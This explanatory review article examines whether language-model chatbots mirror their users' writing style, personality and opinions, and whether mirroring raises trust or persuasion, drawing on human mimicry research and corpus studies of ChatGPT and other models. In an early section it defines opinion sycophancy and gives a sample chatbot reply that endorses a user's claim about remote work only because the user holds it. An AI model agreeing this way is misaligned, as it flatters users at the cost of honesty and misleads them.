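# Language Models That Mirror Their Users: Evidence on Style, Opinion and Trust

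## What mirroring means and why it was expected to build trust

In research on chatbots, mirroring means any shift in a chatbot's output towards its user's style, personality or opinions. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. They often reply to slang with slang and agree when a user states a firm opinion. Since the late 1990s, psychologists have reported that people like someone more when that person copies their gestures or repeats their words. If the same holds for software, users should trust a chatbot more when it resembles them, and that trust should give it more influence over what they believe.

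### Three replies to one message

A user might type, "hey!! new job monday, cant wait to meet everyone lol. its all in the office which is great bc remote work just makes ppl lazy. any tips for week 1??" The message has a casual style, suggests an outgoing personality, and expresses an opinion about remote work. A chatbot can mirror any one of these without mirroring the other two.

A model might reply, "congrats! id write down names as u go n ask ur manager what a good 1st month looks like. not sure remote work makes ppl lazy tho, depends on the job." Here the model copies the user's abbreviations and missing capitals but disputes the user's claim about remote work. This is style matching, adopting the form of someone's language regardless of its content. Researchers call the measured tendency linguistic convergence. They often track it through function words, such as pronouns, articles,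 prepositions and negations, because these appear in text on any topic. One common score, Language Style Matching (LSM), rates how similar two texts are in their use of these words on a scale from 0 to 1.

Personality matching means giving a chatbot traits that resemble the user's own and are expressed in its language. Matching an outgoing user, another chatbot might write, "What a week to look forward to! Introduce yourself to the whole floor on Monday morning and suggest a team lunch. I see remote work differently, since plenty of people work hard at home." The reply uses standard spelling and still disagrees about remote work, but it sounds like one outgoing person talking to another.

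The last reply is sober in tone: "Write down names and ask your manager what a good first month looks like. You are right that remote work makes people lazy, so an office job is the better choice." Only the stance has changed, meaning the position the chatbot takes on a question of fact, value or conduct. The reply is opinion sycophancy if the stance changed because the user holds that view, and would have changed the other way for a user who loves working from home. Agreement based on evidence is not sycophancy, even if the wording is identical. A looser, related category is social sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms the user's actions or self-image more than they deserve without endorsing any explicit claim.

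In ordinary use the three probably often occur together, which makes them hard to study separately. If a user enjoys a chatty reply that also agrees with them, we can't tell whether they enjoyed the chattiness or the agreement.

Tailoring, which means choosing arguments to fit a user's profile, does not belong in this group. A chatbot instructed to defend remote work might tell this sociable user that people who skip the commute have more evenings free for friends. Its position would be fixed in advance, and it might not resemble the user at all.

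### Accommodation and imitation between people

The oldest source of the expectation is communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles developed to explain how and why people adjust their speech and manner to one another. A speaker may converge, for example by shifting accent towards the listener's, often to reduce social distance. According to the theory, the listener's reaction depends on the motive they see in the shift, so convergence may not please a listener who suspects mockery rather than an effort to fit in.

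The first experimental support came from gestures. In *The Chameleon Effect*, Chartrand and Bargh (1999) had 35 students describe photographs with two confederates in turn, assistants who posed as fellow participants. One confederate kept rubbing their face and the other kept shaking their foot, in either order. The students rubbed their faces more when they were with the face-rubber. They also shook their feet more with the foot-shaker, but this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. They smiled 1.03 times a minute with a smiling confederate and 0.36 times with a neutral one. Afterwards, none of them mentioned noticing the confederates' face rubbing or foot shaking.

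A second experiment reversed the roles, and later work on machines relies on its result. The confederate copied the posture and mannerisms of 37 students and sat in a relaxed, neutral position with 35 others. On nine-point scales, the students she copied rated her more likeable (6.62 against 5.91) and the interaction smoother (6.76 against 6.02). Only one of the 37 remarked on a shared posture, and she thought it normal. Earlier studies had only correlated similar posture with rapport. Here the experimenters decided whom to copy, so something about how the confederate treated the two groups caused the difference in liking, though there is some doubt, discussed later, about what it was.

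*Mimicry for money* (van Baaren, 2003) tested verbal mimicry in a restaurant, where a waitress repeated the orders of half her customers word for word and did not repeat the others'. The customers whose orders she repeated left significantly larger tips, and a second experiment found larger tips than in a baseline period before the study. ABC News' *Are You a Good Tipper?* reported that tips almost doubled, although it describes 59 waiting staff where the study's abstract describes one waitress. In a follow-up, van Baaren had servers confirm every order in some way, and verbatim repetition still earned larger tips than a paraphrase or a visible written note. This makes it less likely that diners were simply rewarding the reassurance that the kitchen would get their order right.

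Ireland and colleagues compared pairs' use of function words and reported that those with more similar language style were more likely to form romantic relationships. Lelonkiewicz, Pickering and Branigan (2021), in *Does it pay to imitate?*, describe such findings as correlational. Two people who already like each other may start to talk alike, or a similar background may explain both the shared style and the attraction. If either explanation is right, the findings are not a reason to make a chatbot imitate its user.

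### How the human findings have fared

Few direct replications have tested whether people imitate each other at all. FORRT's *The chameleon effect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt, in which Förster and colleagues (2022) found that people copied smiles but not foot shaking or face rubbing.

There is far more evidence on whether imitation makes people like the imitator. Most of it looks favourable, though less so when one considers what the imitator was compared with. Trzmielewska, Duras and colleagues (2024) pooled 18 results in *Examining the Impact of Control Condition Design in Mimicry–Liking Link Research* and found an average effect of 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology. However, the results varied widely. Studies that compared the mimic with a motionless partner found effects as high as 1.68, while those that used only a partner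 who moved naturally found effects from 0.20 to 0.74.

The team then ran its own experiment, in which 538 people had a seven-minute interview and rated how much they liked the interviewer on a seven-point scale. The median rating was 5.86 for interviewers who mimicked (one passage of the article gives 6.86, which is inconsistent with the quartiles it reports) and 4.79 for interviewers who sat still. Interviewers who made random natural movements and those given no instructions about movement both scored 5.71, and neither group differed reliably from the mimics. Chartrand and Bargh's control was a confederate who held still, so part of what they measured may be a mild dislike of people who do not move. An experiment that compares a matching chatbot with a stilted one could have the same problem.

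The verbal findings also have problems. Lelonkiewicz and colleagues object that the tipping study reports no check on how the waitress otherwise behaved; she may have said less to the customers she did not repeat, and seemed curt. Their own preregistered experiments used a program in place of a human imitator. In the first, 155 people took turns naming pictures with the program, which they believed was a person online. For half the participants, it reused their word for a picture ("eraser" if they had typed "eraser"), and for the rest it used an equally good alternative ("rubber"). Participants rated the partner 5.60 with imitation and 5.57 without. In an investment game afterwards, they put 25.94 and 25.48 credits out of 40 into a shared pool. A second experiment, in which the partners first introduced themselves, also found no effect. Single nouns are only a small part of style, and the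 sample could reliably detect only effects of medium size or larger. Even so, this is the human study that most resembles talking to a chatbot, because the text was typed and a program chose its words.

Some results are less favourable. In *Experiences of mimicry in eating disorders*, participants rated a confederate who mimicked them as less likeable than one who did not. In *Temporal Aspects of Mimicry and Costs of Mimicry* (Hipsz, Muniak and colleagues, 2026), an interviewer echoed people's words during a ten-minute video call. People echoed in the last five minutes had lower self-esteem afterwards than those echoed in the first five (2.31 against 2.77 on a four-point scale), though neither group differed reliably from people who heard no echo. The same article summarises a more favourable restaurant study from 2019, in which mimicry doubled the average tip and a single instance was enough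 to encourage tipping. Together, these results suggest that imitation can help in brief service encounters, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

### From people to machines

Extending these findings to chatbots also requires the assumption that people apply to computers the social norms they apply to each other. This is the "computers are social actors" hypothesis, associated mainly with Clifford Nass and his colleagues in the 1990s. Cox (2024), in *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging*, uses this hypothesis to justify giving chatbots human conversational strategies, and adds that a chatbot that gets them wrong can put users off. If the hypothesis is right, a chatbot that matches its user should gain whatever benefit a person would from doing the same.

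Early tests encouraged this expectation. *Where is the love?* (van Baaren, Janssen and colleagues, 2009), a review by researchers who had done much of the work on mimicry between people, describes an experiment by Bailenson and Yee in which a virtual character copied people's head movements. People found this character more likeable and more persuasive than one that moved its head in other ways. In a second study, a machine copied people's voices, and they again judged it more favourably.

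Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, then tested the effect under tight control. Their avatars either repeated a participant's head and torso movements after a delay or played back natural movements recorded earlier. Among 50 participants, mimicry slightly raised ratings of rapport, though the researchers call this evidence weak, and it did not raise trust. A preregistered follow-up with 40 participants found no effect on liking, rapport or trust.

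There is also a theoretical reason why the benefits of imitation between people may not carry over to chatbots. *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* distinguishes two possible functions of imitation under the "social glue" account, which holds that imitation bonds people together. Imitation might signal affiliation, or it might show that the other party is a responsive living being and not a machine. Chatbot users generally know they are talking to a machine, so if the benefit depends on the second function, mirroring by a chatbot may provide little of it.

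Under the social actors hypothesis, people apply to chatbots both their liking for similarity and their social norms, such as the expectation that a doctor will sound like a doctor. In one of Cox's experiments, a chatbot asked 187 users for their medical history, and they found a formal style more competent and appropriate than a casual one. Such norms could make a health chatbot that answers slang with slang seem less competent or appropriate.

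### How a model can mirror without wanting anything

A chatbot can mirror its users without wanting their approval. Chartrand and Bargh argue that even people need no social goal to imitate others, because their students copied the unsmiling confederate about as much as the smiling one. A language model can come to imitate its users in simpler ways. It produces text piece by piece, each time estimating what is likely to follow everything written so far, including the user's message. In the text it learned from, casual messages tend to get casual replies, so a casual message makes a casual reply more likely. Developers then usually train the model further on human preferences, by having people compare candidate replies and making the kind they favour more frequent. If people even slightly favour replies that agree with them, this training strengthens agreement even if nobody asked for it.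 Prediction seems the more natural explanation for matching style and preference training for matching opinions, though either could contribute to both.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting mirroring to give chatbots influence comes down to four claims:

1. Models mirror their users.
2. Users register the mirroring, knowingly or not.
3. Mirroring raises users' trust and satisfaction.
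4. Raised trust makes users easier to persuade.

To show that a model mirrors its users, researchers need to see its output change with the user. This requires a baseline, such as the same question asked in a different style or by a user with the opposite opinion. Finding that a reply resembles the message before it is not enough, because two texts on the same topic will share words whoever wrote them. Measures of convergence differ mainly in how researchers build the baseline.

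Whether people register mirroring is harder to measure, because they may do so unconsciously. Experimenters can ask people whether they noticed anything or whether the chatbot seemed similar to them. In Hale and Hamilton's first study, nearly a third of participants noticed when an avatar copied them with a one-second delay, but only one in 26 noticed with a three-second delay. When people report nothing, the usual evidence that they registered the mirroring unconsciously is that they trusted the imitator more. The claim that people register mirroring then depends on the claim that it builds trust, and if trust does not rise, researchers cannot tell whether people missed the mirroring or did not care about it. A separate measure, such as perceived similarity, avoids this problem.

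Testing whether mirroring builds trust requires randomly assigning people to a matching or a non-matching chatbot while holding the substance of the replies constant. Otherwise, the effect of better answers could be mistaken for an effect of matching. The non-matching chatbot also needs to be as fluent and natural as the matching one, and Trzmielewska and colleagues' motionless interviewers illustrate why.

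To show that mirroring persuades people by building trust, researchers must record people's views before and after the conversation and compare the change with that in a control group. They must also show that trust produced the effect, because a chatbot might persuade people simply by giving good reasons. Opinion mirroring complicates this because a chatbot that agrees with its user is not, at that moment, moving them toward a different view. Its agreement could strengthen the view they already hold, or build trust that makes it more persuasive on another question. Researchers need different experiments to test these two effects.

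### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Studies of mirroring measure at least four things that people tend not to distinguish in everyday speech. Rated trust is how reliable, honest or caring people rate a chatbot on a questionnaire. Reliance is what they do with its output, such as following its advice or coming back to it. Satisfaction is how much they liked the exchange. Attitude change is how much their stance on an issue shifts.

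These don't always go together. Someone short of time may follow advice from a source they rate poorly, and someone else may enjoy a conversation without believing any of it. The human studies include several examples. Chartrand and Bargh describe a 1969 experiment in which interviewers did not like a mimicking interviewee any better but did judge him to be well informed and to have sound ideas. In earlier work by Lelonkiewicz and colleagues, one experiment found that imitation improved ratings of the interaction but did not change cooperation, and the next found the reverse.

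A chatbot can also improve one outcome while worsening another. Cox had 169 people talk to a health chatbot over three weeks. Some used a version that quoted their earlier messages verbatim. They found it more intelligent and engaging than a version that made no reference to past conversations, but they also worried more about their privacy. The quoting version would have rated highly in a satisfaction survey but might well have rated poorly in a questionnaire about trust.

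## How closely models match the user's writing style

Style is the easiest kind of mirroring to test, because a program can count word classes and reply lengths across thousands of conversations. Most researchers who have done this conclude that models match their users' style. Several add that models "overconverge", meaning they match more closely than people match each other. The evidence for matching is good, but the evidence for overconvergence depends heavily on how researchers score a match and how long the replies are.

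### Two ways to score a match

LSM compares how often a feature occurs in two texts. If *a* is its rate in one text and *b* its rate in the other, then

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b).

Suppose articles make up 8% of the words in a user's message and 12% of the words in the reply. The difference is 4, the sum is 20, and the score is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. Equal rates give a score of 1. If only one of the texts contains articles, the score is 0, however few there are. Researchers usually calculate this for about nine classes of function words and average the results.

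The formula gives the same answer whichever text came first, so it can't show who adjusted to whom. A formal user and a chatbot that is formal with everybody will score highly even though neither has adjusted to the other. Researchers therefore compare real pairs of turns with pairs drawn at random from different conversations.

LSM can also be misleading for short texts. When neither text contains any words from a category, the formula divides zero by zero, and researchers generally count the pair as a perfect match. In one collection of everyday English dialogues, random pairs of turns score 0.81 on negations but 0.41 on prepositions. The negation score is high because most short remarks contain no "not" or "never", so a chatbot that never used negations would appear to match most users on negations.

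The other common measure, which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee used on film dialogue in 2011, does have a direction. It asks how much likelier a reply is to contain a feature when the turn before it did:

score = P(reply has the feature, given that the user's turn has it) − P(reply has the feature).

For example, if a negation appears in 40 of 100 user turns and 50 of the 100 replies, and 28 of the replies to those 40 turns contain one, the score is 28/40 − 50/100 = 0.20. Swapping the roles gives a separate score for how much the user follows the chatbot.

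This conditional score depends only on whether a word class occurs at all, so one "not" in 300 words counts as much as ten. This makes the score sensitive to length. If 98% of a chatbot's replies contain an article, its score for articles cannot exceed 0.02, even if the chatbot adapts perfectly.

Message length can also make one party seem more accommodating than the other. Suppose a word class appears in 40 of a user's 100 messages and 80 of the chatbot's 100 longer replies, and that both use it in 36 exchanges, compared with 32 expected by chance. The chatbot scores 36/40 − 0.80 = 0.10. If the word class also appears in both a reply and the user's next message 36 times, the user scores 36/80 − 0.40 = 0.05. The chatbot appears to converge twice as much only because its replies contain the word class twice as often.

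Style-matching scores can also be too high when long messages draw long replies. *Understanding confounding effects in linguistic coordination* (2014) reanalysed conversations between people and attributed a significant part of their apparent style matching to this tendency. Suppose half of a user's messages are long and get long replies, and the other half are short and get short replies. Long texts contain a quantifier, such as "some" or "many", 80% of the time and short texts 20% of the time, with no other link between message and reply. A reply then has a quantifier 68% of the time after a message that has one, against 50% overall. The matching score is the difference, 0.18, even though the replies match the messages only in length.

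### Models completing other people's conversations

*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025; published in conference proceedings in 2026) makes the broadest comparison of models. The researchers took English dialogues between two people and had a model take over one speaker's part from the sixth turn onwards. They could then compare the model's reply with a human reply to the same message and with a random line from elsewhere in the collection. The dialogues came from DailyDialog (everyday conversations written by learners of English), film scripts and interviews on the American radio network NPR.

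They tested sixteen models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families, which anyone can download and run. The models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Each size came in a pretrained version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer requests as chatbots do.

Sixteen models were each tested on three collections of conversations, giving 48 combinations. In all 48, the models repeated the other speaker's proper nouns significantly more than random lines did. They reused more of the previous turn's words in 41 combinations and came closer to its length in 39. Their average language style matching (LSM) score for function words was above the random level in 44. So models adjust to the text they are given, and the result doesn't depend on one model or one kind of conversation.

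Results were more mixed when models were compared with people. Models reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than the human reply did in 79% of combinations, and matched its length more closely in 62.5%. They scored higher than the human reply on proper nouns in 35% of combinations, and on individual classes of function words in 10% to 56%. The length figure needs some caution because at least one column of the published length scores must be wrong. Each of the sixteen models has the same score, to five decimal places, for the film scripts as for the radio interviews.

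Instruction tuning affected style matching more than model size did. On averaged function words, pretrained models scored above the human reply in 18 of their 24 combinations, and instruction-tuned models did so in 9 of theirs. All four combinations that scored below the random level involved tuned models. On DailyDialog, for example, human replies averaged 0.538 and random lines 0.505. The largest Gemma model scored 0.566 in its pretrained version and 0.493 after tuning, so its tuned replies matched the user's function words less than unrelated lines did. Proper nouns showed the opposite pattern. The same tuned model had a 6.7% overlap with the previous turn, compared with 2.0% for its pretrained version and 1.5% for people. Larger models tended to match slightly less, but none of the correlations with size was statistically significant.

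These models were continuing a script, which is not quite what a chatbot does. Each reply could also contain at most 40 tokens (words or parts of words), so the models could not produce the long answers chatbot users are used to.

### Real conversations with ChatGPT

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real conversations from WildChat, a collection of about a million exchanges with ChatGPT that users agreed to share. The conversations analysed were with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI first released in 2023 or earlier. Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages and calculated the conditional score in both directions, for function words and for the 100 most common nouns. The study compared these with two English collections of conversations between people, DailyDialog again and technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

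| Conditional score, English | ChatGPT following the user | User following ChatGPT | People, DailyDialog | People asking for Ubuntu help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | .086 | .048 | .028 | .020 |
| Impersonal pronouns | .051 | .031 | .048 | .022 |
| Articles | .041 | .028 | .046 | .024 |
| Conjunctions | .035 | .021 | .038 | .025 |
| Prepositions | .022 | .018 | .030 | .019 |
| Auxiliary verbs | .033 | .022 | .015 | .013 |
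| Adverbs | .063 | .032 | .039 | .018 |
| Negations | .213 | .081 | −.005 | .012 |
| Quantifiers | .067 | .033 | .084 | .040 |
| Average, function words | .068 | .035 | .036 | .022 |
| Nouns | .442 | .141 | .132 | .104 |

ChatGPT's function-word average was about twice the user's, and its noun score was about three times the user's. The other seven languages showed the same imbalance. ChatGPT's function-word score ranged from .048 in Portuguese to .135 in Italian. However, the Italian average covers only five word classes, and quantifiers account for much of it. ChatGPT's noun score ranged from .360 in Turkish to .590 in Chinese.

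These scores did not rise consistently from turn to turn, as they should if a chatbot gradually learned its user's style. Blevins fitted 32 trend lines, one for each combination of language, speaker and type of word. Ten were significant, some rising and some falling. In English, ChatGPT followed the user's nouns slightly more as conversations went on, while in Chinese it followed them much less.

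Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, analysed 1,319 longer English conversations from a later release of WildChat, this time with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They recorded the rates of ten word classes in each turn and calculated how similar the rates were in neighbouring turns. They then subtracted the similarity to a random turn from another conversation. GPT-4o's replies were .068 more similar to the preceding message than to a random user's message, while users' messages were .037 more similar to the preceding reply than to a random reply. (The .068 has nothing to do with the same figure from Blevins, which is a difference between probabilities.)

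Most of the model's adjustment came in its first reply, where the gap was .171. The gap then stayed at about .068 for the next ten replies. One reason may be that the first reply answers the user's fullest description of what they want. Opening messages are probably also longer than later ones, and longer texts give steadier word rates, which would raise the similarity without any extra adaptation. Chen and colleagues mention that standing instructions or memory settings, which the data do not include, may also have contributed.

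Their random turns did not come from conversations on the same topic, so some of the gap reflects subject matter. Two people discussing a programming error will both write the way people usually do about programming. They broke down the results for users by topic, and the gap was .055 in coding conversations and .061 in creative writing, but only .018 in the mixed group that fitted no topic category.

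In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) kept the topic constant by having GPT-4o discuss what makes a day good. They gave it 17 different "language personas" and paired each with every other. After they removed conversations that became repetitive, 124 remained. The odds that a grammatical construction in the last half of a conversation had appeared in the other speaker's first half were about 22% higher than the odds that it had appeared in an unrelated conversation. In 650 telephone calls between people, the odds were about 26% higher. By this measure, GPT-4o adapted roughly as much as people did.

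They also followed one pair of personas through 506 conversations and found that the personas' grammar became steadily more alike, with the largest change near the start. They didn't compare this second result with unrelated conversations, so the grammar might have converged only because both personas drifted back towards GPT-4o's usual way of writing as their initial instructions receded.

### Do models overconverge?

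The noun scores are the most dramatic evidence of overconvergence, but also the hardest to interpret. The English list includes "code", "function", "file", "error" and "data". A user who asks how to open a file in Python will get an answer containing the word "file", because no other word makes sense. Blevins tried to avoid this by keeping only nouns that have a synonym in a standard dictionary database, but those synonyms do not always fit the context. Repeating a politically loaded noun can also imply agreement with the user, which is a matter of opinion as well as style.

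The Ubuntu chats partly answer this objection. Volunteers who help with Ubuntu also have to mention the user's file or driver, yet they scored only about .10 on nouns, where ChatGPT scored .44. However, the volunteers wrote far less. The ChatGPT sample has about eleven times as much text, although both samples have the same number of conversations and the same average number of turns. A one-line reply has little room to repeat the user's nouns, while an answer of several paragraphs will mention most of what the user mentioned, whatever its style. Blevins describes no adjustment for length, and without one the noun scores cannot show that ChatGPT favours the user's vocabulary more than a person writing at the same length would.

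The result for function words depends largely on negations. Without them, the other eight classes in the table average .050 for ChatGPT, .041 for people in DailyDialog and .023 for people asking for Ubuntu help. ChatGPT scored below the DailyDialog speakers on articles, conjunctions, prepositions and quantifiers. Its negation score of .213 probably reflects what users asked about. For example, if a user writes that their program does not run, the reply will explain why it does not run.

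Long replies also affect the measurement of function words in another way, as the earlier arithmetic shows. In the GPT-4o conversations, the median user turn had 18 tokens and the median reply had 271. Nearly all replies of that length will contain an article and a preposition, so ChatGPT has little room to score well on these classes. But its greater use of the rarer classes inflates its score relative to the user's. Reply length could therefore largely explain why ChatGPT appears to converge twice as much as its users. Chen and colleagues' result is less vulnerable to this problem because they compared rates rather than mere presence, and they still found that the model converged 1.8 times as much as the user. Even this difference partly reflects conversational role, because a reply has to answer the message before it, while the user's next message can be about anything.

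Some of the overconvergence that Blevins and colleagues found in their dialogue-completion study comes from models using certain kinds of words less often than people do. Only 27% of the DailyDialog turns that the models replied to contained a quantifier. The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers than people did, at similar rates whether or not the other speaker had just used one. LSM treats a reply without quantifiers as a perfect match for a message without them, so the model scored 0.69 on this class, while the human replies scored 0.59. The researchers suggest that this lower use explains at least part of the result. The tuned Gemma model, by contrast, used more conjunctions than the human speaker in 47% of its replies, and so appeared to converge less. Neither score is strong evidence of whether the model was responding to the user.

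The film scripts were also a weak human baseline. Their original lines matched the preceding turn significantly better than random lines did on only one of nine classes of function words, so screenwriters apparently write little convergence into their dialogue. A model could exceed that level by matching the preceding turn only slightly.

Some studies of chatbot conversations find much less matching of style. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a conference paper from August 2026, covers 148,484 conversations between people and AI systems in mainland China and Hong Kong. About 77% of the conversations converged in meaning, but about 57% diverged in language, which would fit if the two parties often settle on a topic but keep their own ways of writing. The AI systems led the accommodation that did occur. Judging whether models overconverge would also require knowing how often the language of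 two people diverges.

In *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether two speakers' sentences become more similar in complexity during a conversation. They divided each conversation into eight phases and checked whether the gap in complexity narrowed, then shuffled the turns and checked again to estimate how often this would happen by chance. In German conversations where one person explained a board game to another, the gap in a combined complexity score narrowed 76% of the time, compared with 48% after shuffling. In 7,850 English conversations with various chatbots, it narrowed 41% of the time, compared with 47% after shuffling. Four of the five collections of human conversations showed convergence on at least one of four complexity scores, though one did so only by a lenient standard of significance. Neither the English nor the German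 chatbot conversations showed convergence on any of the four.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings on ChatGPT, because Wang and colleagues looked for a gap that closes over time, and GPT-4o did most of its adjusting in the first reply, leaving little gap to close. They also tried a measure that can match a change in one aspect of a speaker's syntax, such as the depth of the sentence structure, with a change in a different aspect of the other speaker's. The pattern reversed on that measure, with both sets of chatbot conversations converging but only one of the five human collections doing so.

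Even the human benchmark changes with the measure. Kandra and colleagues found that speakers in Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls, adopted each other's grammar. Chen and colleagues used the same collection and found that speakers' function words were less similar to their partner's than to a stranger's, by .031. In a phone call one person often tells a story while the other says "uh-huh", and this counts as divergence in a score based on neighbouring turns. Whether models converge more than people therefore depends on the feature, the measure and the kind of conversation. Fairly secure evidence shows that pretrained models reuse more of the user's words than people do in short dialogues. In real chatbot use, the evidence suggests that models match users' function words about as much as people match each other's, with large differences between models.

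### Copying or social adjustment

Communication accommodation theory holds that people match each other's speaking style partly for social reasons. A model might have learned to do the same from human conversations in its training text, or because the people who rate its answers prefer ones that sound like them. A simpler possibility is that models tend to reuse wording and style from the text they are given.

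Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of copying in *Llama See, Llama Do*, which asked models simple factual questions, sometimes after an unrelated piece of text. Any word in that text became more likely as the answer, even a single word picked at random. For example, putting "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made a model give "Promotion" a higher probability as the colour. Such words usually had an initial probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and the preceding text could raise this by a factor of 10 to 100. The effect appeared in every model tested, with or without instruction tuning. Niu and colleagues call it "contextual entrainment" and say they do not mean to suggest any link to how people adapt to one another.

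*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended this to whole sentences in 26 models. For six of them, Liu and Chu looked closely at how likely the model was to give a particular sentence as its answer. Putting that sentence in the prompt made each of its tokens about seven times as likely, on average. They traced much of this increase to 2–4% of the models' attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text. Switching off those heads roughly halved the effect, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads barely changed it.

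Models probably acquire this habit by learning to predict text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counted words in English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. A model trained on such text will learn to predict repetition. This evidence mainly concerns vocabulary, but copying can also extend to style. Liu and Chu found that larger models were less likely to repeat a sentence exactly, but more likely to favour other sentences on a similar topic. They suggest that larger models pick up the topic and style of the context as well as its individual words.

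The effects of instruction tuning offer a way to compare the two explanations. Blevins and colleagues found that tuning mostly reduces style matching, whereas it should increase it if raters reward replies that sound like the user. But the tendency to copy can remain after tuning. In Liu and Chu's experiments, the boost a sentence received from being in the prompt was nearly the same before and after tuning (2.42 and 2.32 for Gemma, 2.11 and 2.14 for Llama, on a logarithmic scale). Tuning did reduce how much the context damaged the models' answers to factual questions, by 40% to 70%.

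Tuning may give a model its own style, with full sentences, more conjunctions and a tendency to add information. This style may compete with the model's tendency to match the user's text, which would explain why tuned models match function words less. The tuned style would also explain why they repeat proper nouns more, since a helpful answer usually names the thing the user asked about.

Another result from the dialogue-completion study fits copying better than an effort to accommodate the other speaker. Blevins and colleagues compared a model's first line with each of the five turns before it. The line generally resembled the earlier turns of the person the model was replacing more than those of the person it was answering. People show the same pattern because each person has a consistent style. In a model, it suggests that matching the other speaker is a by-product of continuing the document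 consistently.

This evidence doesn't rule out some learned social adjustment. People adjust their style to each other in conversation, so a model trained to predict conversations could learn to do the same. Raters' preferences could also slightly increase style matching, and a model's house style could hide that increase. An experiment could separate copying from social adjustment by giving a model the same slang-filled paragraph once as the user's message and once as a document to summarise. Copying would affect the model's style in both cases, while social adjustment should appear mainly when the paragraph is the user's message. The studies described here did not make that comparison.

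### Newer models

The newest models named in studies of unprompted matching are GPT-4o, from 2024, and Gemma 3, from 2025. Tuning and size both seem to affect matching, so results for these models may not hold for those that people use in late 2026.

Research on newer models tests how they respond when told to adopt a style. *Back in Style* (2026) had models play users with specified writing habits and measured how closely their messages followed the specification, with 1 meaning perfect agreement in ranking. For chat acronyms such as "lol", GPT-5 mini scored .84 when the prompt explicitly defined the habit, while the older GPT-4o mini scored .31. Both scored 0 when the prompt gave only a general type of person. For message length, Claude Opus 5 reached .83 with explicit definitions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed around zero. Some recent models can therefore imitate a style very well on request,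 but this does not show that they do it unasked.

Developers can also instruct a model not to match the user's style. *PersonaFactory* (2026), a project that generates synthetic users, prompts a model to choose a response style that suits a particular person and to adapt to the user's needs without copying typos or slang. A chatbot with such an instruction might give a hurried user short answers in standard spelling, which would match the user's writing in length but in little else. How closely a current chatbot matches its user may depend as much on these instructions as on what the model learned.

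### How far users match the model

Users can also adapt to the chatbot, in which case a similarity score meant to measure the chatbot's adjustment will include some of the user's. In Blevins's English sample, users followed ChatGPT's use of function words about as much as people in DailyDialog followed each other's (.035 and .036), and somewhat more than people asking for Ubuntu help did (.022). For nouns, ChatGPT users scored .141, slightly above both human comparisons. The difference was clearer for negations, where ChatGPT users scored .081 and the scores between people were close to zero. Blevins concludes that people adapt to a fluent chatbot as they would to a person.

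The users' score may be an underestimate. The measure compares how often a user uses a word class after replies that contain it with how often they use it after replies in general. When replies are long, nearly all of them contain the word class, so the two rates are almost the same and the user's score is lower. People in DailyDialog wrote turns of similar length, so their scores were not lowered in this way.

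In earlier experiments, people aligned their language more with a partner they believed to be a computer than with one they believed to be human, in both typed and spoken conversation, according to *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026). They seem to have assumed that a simple system would understand only the words it used itself. Few people now think this of a chatbot. In a 2025 study of spoken dialogue, people aligned their sentence structure less with a partner they believed to be artificial, even though the same human assistant spoke in both conditions.

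Chen and colleagues found that users, unlike GPT-4o, became gradually more similar to their partner during a conversation. The change was small and came only from "I", "you" and related pronouns. Users wrote "I" less often as conversations went on, which brought them closer to GPT-4o's relatively impersonal style. But people on the telephone also say "I" less as a call goes on, so the chatbot probably didn't cause all of this shift. Individual conversations varied widely, and users' overall similarity to GPT-4o rose in only 50.2% of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the pronoun shift may reflect a change in how users present themselves. To test that, researchers would need to change the chatbot's style partway through a conversation and see whether users follow.

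## Whether matching the user's style raises trust and satisfaction

Few experiments can show whether users trust or enjoy a chatbot more when it matches their style. The only experiment to report higher trust across all its participants had no control group.

One difficulty is building a non-matching chatbot for comparison. Blevins and colleagues found that language models adapt to their users' text unprompted, so the "non-matching" chatbot in a recent experiment probably already matches its users, and the experiment can only test the effect of additional matching. Older systems relied more on scripts or a hidden human operator, which made them easier to control but less like the chatbots people use now.

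### Two voice assistants from 2019

Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues (2019), in *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent*, had 30 people talk to a voice agent for an average of 18 minutes about everyday matters, such as planning a trip to London or choosing a film. A neural network trained on Twitter conversations produced most of the agent's replies, and scripts supplied the rest. The agent matched the style of 15 participants. It ranked its ten best candidate replies by how closely they resembled the person's recent speech in length, repetition and pronoun use, and it raised or lowered its pitch, volume and speed when the person did. It did neither with the other 15.

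People rated the interaction about the same whether or not the agent matched their style (p = .84), and their trust in the agent did not differ significantly (p = .22). The trust result is too imprecise to show that matching has no effect. Trust was about 0.46 standard deviations higher with matching, but with groups of 15 the true effect could be anywhere from a modest loss of trust to a very large gain.

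The researchers had expected matching to appeal mainly to people with what the linguist Deborah Tannen calls a "high consideration" style, who leave longer pauses and keep their voices moderate. People with a "high involvement" style speak faster and louder and often talk over others. High-consideration participants did trust the matching agent more (4.56 versus 3.6 for the other version), but only nine of them used the matching agent and five used the other. High-involvement participants rated the two almost equally (4.3 and 4.36). The difference in how the two groups responded to matching, which is a better test of the prediction, was not statistically significant (p = .079). The article's abstract mentions the subgroup finding but not the overall null result.

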